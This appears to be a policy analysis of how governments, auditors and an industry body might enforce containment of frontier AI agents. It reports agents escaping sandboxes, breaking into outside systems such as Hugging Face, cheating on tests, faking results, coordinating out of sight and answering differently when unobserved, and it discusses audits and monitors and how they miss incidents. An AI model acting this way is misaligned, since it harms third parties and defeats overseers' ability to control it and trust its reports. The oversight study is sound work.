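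Trump prefers to call the accord "morally binding", and its text allows for later laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presents it as proof that companies are accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, takes a middle position, arguing that self-regulation can work if companies collaborate with the government and others (Council on Foreign Relations, *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*).

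Public promises have some legal weight. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and its chair, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force that oversees the accord. The commission might bring a case against a company that announced an audit and never commissioned one, but it would have a harder time against a company that commissioned a weak audit and described it accurately.

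### Incident reports without a penalty

The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, soon had a case. In early October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its testing models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. Officials processed none of them, and nobody had broken into the department's systems. An Anthropic model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

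The task force responded that companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm, and called this "not optional". Its statement did not explain how officials would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and reported them within about two weeks. Finding them had taken much longer, more than four months for the application in May. A demand for immediate reports can shorten only the time between discovery and reporting.

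The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. This started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The period ends on 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches and other problems. The task force also commissioned a report that will cover "model control and accountability". The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

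### Is this licensing without a statute?

Critics of different political leanings argue that the administration already runs a licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. In its account, the export controls on Anthropic's models turned a voluntary framework into something far more consequential and soon affected other developers. On 26 June, two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch by 8 July.

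OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's products offline without a public explanation. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also refers to a "de facto licensing regime", which he expects to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy.

Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a model before an election and denies it to the other. The Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when the Commerce Department acted, so outsiders can't easily tell whether security was the only motive. Courts offer limited help because Congress exempted export-control decisions from most judicial review.

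The administration's approach does have the advantage of speed. The directive to Anthropic took effect the same day, and officials prepared the review framework in about two months, whereas the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems by 16 months. A regulator that must consult for a year before acting would be too slow to respond to a model that can already attack hospitals.

Classifying the tests also makes sense because detailed results could show attackers which models are useful to them, and developers who knew the questions could train their models to pass. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified process with the EU's published criteria and suggests that the agencies are meant to keep updating the process as frontier models advance.

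These reasons justify secrecy for the tests but not for the procedure. The government could publish who decides, how long a review lasts, what happens when a model fails and how a developer can appeal, without revealing the test questions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release the framework on 9 September. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe deployments, provided the law sets out a transparent and fair process for using it. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. So the critics have a stronger case against the lack of public rules than against the power itself.

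### Does review before release reach internal tests?

The worst break-in of 2026 involved a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a review that starts up to 30 days before release would not have covered it.

A model that a company plans to release goes through months of training and testing before it is nearly ready to launch. By the time reviewers see it, agents running on it may already have had many chances to escape. Nolan describes internal use as a blind spot in many earlier proposals.

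Under the framework, companies would reportedly keep models submitted for review in high-security environments, record access in detail and limit employees' use. These containment measures resemble the ones OpenAI's research environment needed in May, but they apply only during the review, which comes near the end of development.

The accord goes further because its first layer covers training as well as deployment. The October demand for incident reports also covers internal tests, where the visa applications originated. But neither has a stated penalty. Export controls do carry penalties, and the June directive applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, but the government used these controls to address misuse by customers. No American arrangement yet both covers internal tests and gives the federal government clear power to stop one.

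A better trigger for review would be a change in risk. For example, a developer might have to notify an authority before running a cybersecurity test with a model's safeguards off, or before giving such a model internet access. That rule would have covered the tests at OpenAI and Irregular, whatever the companies planned to do with the models afterwards.

### The UK and the EU

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), like CAISI, relies on cooperation. No statute lets it demand a model, stop a test or fine a developer. In practice it does have access, and Anthropic lists it among the organisations that tested Fable 5's safeguards before the model's June launch. AISI staff can also publish uncomfortable findings, including the report on their own agents' attempts to deceive real people in July. GitHub, where much of this took place, confirmed that the activity broke its terms of service. Government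 testers therefore need the same outside checks on their sandboxes as developers do.

The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers on paper. It is part of the European Commission, which gets these powers from Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act. The Commission can require a provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents. If the documents aren't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code. It can also require the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

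| Body | Obtain information | Test or inspect | Order a halt | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | By agreement | By agreement | No | No |
| Review under Order 14409 | If the developer takes part | Up to 30 days before release | No | No |
| US Commerce Department | As a condition of lifting controls | Through access that Anthropic promised | Can bar foreign users, as in June | Fines and prison for violations |
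| Super Intelligence Force | Demands incident reports | Relies on companies' auditors | No stated power | No stated penalty |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | By agreement | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Can require documents | Can evaluate a model | Can require withdrawal from the EU market | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

The European Commission has been able to fine model providers only since August 2026, so it has had little time to show how firmly it will use its powers. Those powers are also tied to the EU market. If the Commission ordered a company in California to withdraw a model from that market, the company could still run the model in its own test environment. If the company sold related models in Europe, the Commission could still ask about its testing practices, but it would have difficulty stopping a particular test at short notice.

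### The United States and China

American and Chinese companies both develop models that can leave a sandbox, and an escaped agent can reach computers in either country. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes how far apart the two governments were by July. In September, after a summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

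Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said that AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

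An incident channel could still be useful. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese bank during a test, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick call could prevent retaliation and help the bank close the breach. But each side would learn only what the other knows and chooses to share. Google took about two months to learn of its agents' break-ins, so it could not have told either government before then.

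### Proposals for a stronger national regulator

In September, Trump considered setting up a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times. Members of Congress have proposed a more formal arrangement in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argues that oversight belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The Center for American Progress mentions an AI Kill Switch Act. It wants any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to override the restriction.

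*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models and the expansion of a system's permissions. It also proposes risk thresholds at which development must stop, and emergency pauses that either technical staff or leaders can start. The proposals are designed for a single, centralised project, so applying them to half a dozen competing companies would require changes.

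Giving a regulator authority over agents' permissions would directly limit the damage an agent could do. But developers change these permissions constantly, and a regulator that had to approve every change would soon stop examining them carefully. It would do better to review a few major changes, such as giving internet access to a model with its safeguards off, and leave the rest to the developer's own rules.

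A civilian agency would also need experts who can read a network configuration, and it would compete with developers to hire them. It could still draw on the NSA for classified tests. Its main advantage would be a public procedure, which would let a developer know in advance what the agency could order and challenge a bad decision afterwards. A statute could still let the agency act quickly by allowing it to order an immediate halt for a few days, and a court or an independent panel would decide whether to extend it.

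Creating such a body faces political resistance. All 20 members of the G20, including China and Russia, have endorsed the non-binding Carolina Principles, which advise countries to avoid new regulatory agencies for AI. Leaders are due to adopt them formally in December.

### What could an international inspector verify?

The UN Secretary-General called for a global system of AI governance in July. The Straits Times reported that Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. A convention on containment would need a way to check whether each country's developers complied.

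Without seeing the model's weights, an inspector could compare a hash of the sandbox's settings with the hash of an approved version, and run a harmless program inside the sandbox that tries to contact an outside address. The program would have exposed the open connection in Irregular's tests within minutes. It would probably have found nothing at OpenAI, where direct connections were blocked and the agents got out through a shared service. The inspector would therefore also need a list of every service the sandbox could reach and every credential the agents shared.

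A single visit says little about the rest of the year. Suppose a developer leaves a connection open 10% of the time. One unannounced visit has a 10% chance of catching it, and the chance that at least one of twelve visits does is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72, or 72%

if the visits are far enough apart to be independent. If the developer knows the dates in advance, it can close the connection each time.

A permanent recorder on the outgoing network line would cover the time between inspections. It could log the destination and volume of traffic without reading the contents, which would protect most trade secrets. Even this limited record can be useful, since an alert about unusual data transfers revealed AISI's own incident. The inspector would own the recorder, so the developer's agents could not edit its logs.

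None of these checks can prove that the isolation software has no unknown flaws or that the inspected data centre is the only one running the model. Nuclear inspectors can measure and seal uranium, but a company can copy a model's weights to another building in hours. An inspectorate would also have to account for the computers large enough to run a frontier model, and governments would probably resist giving foreign inspectors access to the ones they use for defence.

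Each country could start by inspecting its own developers using the same published checks and sharing the results through the planned incident channel. The other country would still have to trust those results, but it could compare them with any break-ins it detected on its own networks.

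## Can auditors and an industry body enforce containment?

No international inspector exists yet, and CAISI and the UK's AISI see only what developers agree to show them. Private evaluators already do some of the checking, and the companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December. An auditor can report a weak sandbox but can't order anyone to fix it, so its findings matter only if somebody else can act on them.

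### What an audit of containment would examine

An auditor would compare a developer's sandboxes, permissions and monitoring with a written standard, or at least with what the developer says about them. It could use six kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Design documents | Which barriers the developer intended, and whether the plan has gaps | Whether anyone built the system that way |
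| Configuration | Which destinations, credentials and permissions the software allows today | Last month's settings, or unknown flaws in the software |
| Access records | Which accounts used a service, and when | Anything the software didn't record |
| Tests of the boundary | That a particular route is open | That every other route is closed |
| Samples of transcripts | How agents behaved in those runs | How they behaved in the rest, or what they left unwritten |
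| Staff interviews | What people knew, and who could stop a run | Problems that nobody noticed |

An auditor at OpenAI in early July 2026 would have needed several kinds of evidence. A design document could accurately have described the agents as having no direct internet access. The configuration would have shown that they all used the same credential for the shared package service, and access records might have shown agents gaining administrator rights over that service on 26 June. Interviews might have been the quickest source, because one team had already seen the agents' message board.

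Transcripts, the text records of what agents wrote and did, contain the most detail but are hard to sample. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered outside systems. If an auditor read n of those transcripts at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the six would be about

1 − (1 − n ÷ 141,006)⁶

With 1,000 transcripts, the chance is 4%. To reach 95%, the auditor would have to read about 55,000.

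Auditors therefore have to search for signs of trouble, but a search can also miss them. Anthropic missed its fourth incident at first and found the overlooked transcripts in August only because it was assembling material for METR. In the wider search that followed, a first scan selected 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. A reviewing model that shares the agent's blind spots may wrongly classify the same actions as justified, so an outside auditor should run some searches of its own.

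Transcripts also don't establish why an agent acted. Anthropic's researchers now say they should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when they had only its writing to go on. Questioning the model afterwards was no more reliable, since Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

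The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against users' intentions, breaking out of tests or faking results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. These experts could then restart a run with one piece of evidence changed, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, to see whether the model still attacks.

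Reviews based on documents are much more limited. For its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) drew on non-public material and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Such a review can test an argument thoroughly, but it can't confirm that a network connection is closed. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers sandboxing during training and testing in about a page of an appendix, which is too little for anyone to judge a network configuration.

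### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The August report argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

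A conclusion that depends on models' limited capabilities goes out of date quickly. The review appeared in October, about three months after the date it assessed, and models had improved in the meantime. The safeguards would have to improve as well for the risk to stay low.

Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report also led Jurkovic and colleagues to judge Anthropic's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested.

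The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". The terms of the review allowed Anthropic to remove passages or block publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's check. But if Anthropic had blocked the review, the public might never have known it existed.

Anthropic has since widened METR's access. Under an agreement announced in September, METR is investigating the four incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems. METR can see transcripts from outside the incident periods, and Anthropic's staff are allowed to share confidential information with it. The initial term is eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension.

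In October, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six evaluators working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. The company can't veto publication of their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

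The first results show how much redactions can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Outsiders therefore know what kind of evidence is missing but can't check whether METR interpreted it correctly, and METR acknowledges that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

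An evaluator with access can still reveal when a public statement is too reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

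Reviews can also lead a company to correct its claims. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, along with an updated review in which METR anticipated changes to the report. There is less public evidence that a review has led a developer to change a sandbox.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let three researchers from AI safety organisations, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work on its premises for a total of six days. They studied how the agents behaved, reasoned and cooperated, and found that agents had cheated on their tests and coordinated their work over several days. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from redactions they noted in the text. noze's *The METR investigation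 into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes them as saying they took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the investigators' analysis ran to 91 pages, while OpenAI's own report, published the same day, had 37. The three investigators worked for six days, which gave them at most 18 working days between them. With about 1,200 agents on the message board, each investigator would have had to cover about 67 agents a day, so they couldn't have read everything themselves.

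Greenblatt notes that OpenAI also chose to count only 7 to 13 July as part of the incident. That period covers the attack on Hugging Face but leaves out the warnings that staff missed in May and June. The public relies largely on OpenAI's own account of those failures.

A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* praises the investigators but argues that OpenAI got credit for an independent investigation without allowing one. The reader wants investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggests making investigations compulsory when an incident is severe enough. The NTSB has the legal power to demand evidence, and an airline can't limit an NTSB investigation to a particular week.

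### How independent are the evaluators?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank can't send its supervisors away, whereas Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

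Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets its own conditions for evaluators, who shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions don't cover friendships, and some evaluators may find them hard to meet. For example, Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and the two companies announced a partnership in 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's clients.

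METR's record suggests that the companies it evaluates have not captured it. It publicly called Anthropic's report inadequate even though Anthropic had the right to block the review. It also found several new vulnerabilities in a trial test of OpenAI's monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The greater weakness is that the companies decide when METR gets access, what it can see and, in part, what it can publish.

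Evaluators are also scarce. If each of the accord's six companies took a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, together they would need 36 people who understand both frontier models and their failures. Illinois will add to the demand in 2028, when it makes audits compulsory. Ordinary security auditors could check network settings and credentials, leaving the scarcer specialists to study the models. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face points out that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

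Invited evaluators can investigate an incident sooner than a new regulator could. The METR and Redwood report appeared about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident, and few governments could assemble a team with the same skills in that time. Invited evaluators can also examine models that a company uses only internally, which a government review before release would miss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from internally used agents with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

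Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the OpenAI investigation, thinks talk of auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, she says companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. She thinks investigators should first produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy methods that work, outside scientists could take part, and everyone could judge how good the evaluators were.

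This argument is strong on the question of whether a model might try to escape human control, because nobody has a settled way to measure that. It is weaker for much of containment, where some claims are already precise enough to test, such as "No agent in this environment can reach an outside address" and "Staff paused every run within 30 minutes of a severe alert." Auditors could start with claims like these while researchers work on the harder ones.

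### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Auditors need a common standard, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are setting up a body to write one, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the organisation's funding because it would need highly paid experts and a lot of computing power.

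Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch an industry standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies have not announced how it would enforce those standards.

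Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it, but its power comes from federal law. The Securities Exchange Act requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join, and puts FINRA under the oversight of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

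| | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Federal law | Agreement between companies |
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerage firms | Voluntary |
| Government oversight | The SEC approves most rules and can overturn penalties | None planned |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion, bans on individuals | Not announced |
| If a firm leaves | It generally can't trade for the public | It can carry on developing AI |

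In 2024, a federal appeals court held that even FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court was concerned about a private body using government power without supervision.

The new authority could still penalise its members under a contract in which they agree in advance to pay fines, or to let it publish their failures and withdraw their certification. But a member can resign, so the authority can be strict only if membership is valuable. Suppose leaving would cost a company $10 million in lost business. If the authority fined it $50 million for running dangerous tests without live monitoring, the company would do better to leave, and the same is true of any fine above $10 million.

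Companies outside the group worry that it will favour its founders. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accuses the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He is partly speaking as a competitor, but the objection is serious. A standard that only the richest developers could afford to meet would shut out smaller ones, and an agreement between rivals to slow down or exclude a company could break competition law. FINRA has some protection from such claims because the SEC supervises it, but the new body would not have that protection.

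Pre-release tests would also miss models kept for internal use, so standards for incident reports and auditors could be more useful for containment. For example, the authority could require live monitoring and a connection test whenever a member switches off a model's safeguards. It could probably write such a rule in weeks, while the EU's technical standards are already late.

### Liability and insurance

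Courts and insurers could make it more expensive to ignore such a standard. Since January 2026, a California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. So a developer can't avoid liability just because its agents escaped a sandbox on their own. The victim must still prove the rest of the case, including carelessness if the claim is for negligence. A widely accepted standard would help with that, because a court could ask whether the developer met it.

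From 9 December 2026, new product liability rules in Europe apply to software, including AI. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving negligence, mainly for injury, damage to their property or loss of personal data files. Only individuals can claim, so neither Hugging Face nor the wholesaler could use these rules. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so businesses depend mostly on their contracts and national law.

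If an auditor warns a developer about an open connection and the developer does nothing, the report becomes evidence against the developer in a liability case. That gives the developer a reason to fix the fault, but also a reason to commission narrower audits or have lawyers keep the results confidential. A law that required audits and publication of their main findings would reduce the temptation to narrow audits or hide their results.

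Insurers can reward good containment directly. In the earlier wholesaler example, a daily payment limit cut the maximum expected loss from €20,000 to €100. An insurer that based premiums on expected losses could offer a large discount for that one setting at the bank and ask for proof of it.

Insurance for AI agents is at an early stage. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines a security standard for agents with independent audits and insurance cover. Other insurers are withdrawing. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

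Insurers have reason to be cautious, because they have few past losses from which to calculate a price and one flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of customers on the same day. The losses from a frontier developer's worst failure could also exceed what any insurer would cover. Insurance is therefore more likely to improve containment at companies like the wholesaler than at OpenAI or Anthropic.

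### Limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that developers could raise the limit over time, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

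OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability for each next word (strictly, each word or part of a word). If it gave the words that actually followed the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, works on any text, and doesn't depend on a set of tasks that will soon be too easy for models.

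Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer might make a model predict the test passages badly without making it worse at breaking into computers.

Kaplan's third objection is the most important for containment. A limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI found that this kind of training had rewarded some of its agents for probing systems and getting around restrictions. A badly chosen limit could therefore encourage the behaviour that sandboxes have to contain.

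Direct tests of dangerous skills, such as breaking into computers or working for days without human help, would fit the purpose better, though models may recognise a test and developers may train for it. No measure of the model alone can show how much damage an agent could do, because that depends on what it can access.

The proposal would also require a developer to stop at the limit if it couldn't prove its safeguards were adequate, which would give auditors a power they now lack. The proof would need to be much stronger than what developers publish today. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion in October mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. A developer asking permission to build a more capable model could not rely on that argument.
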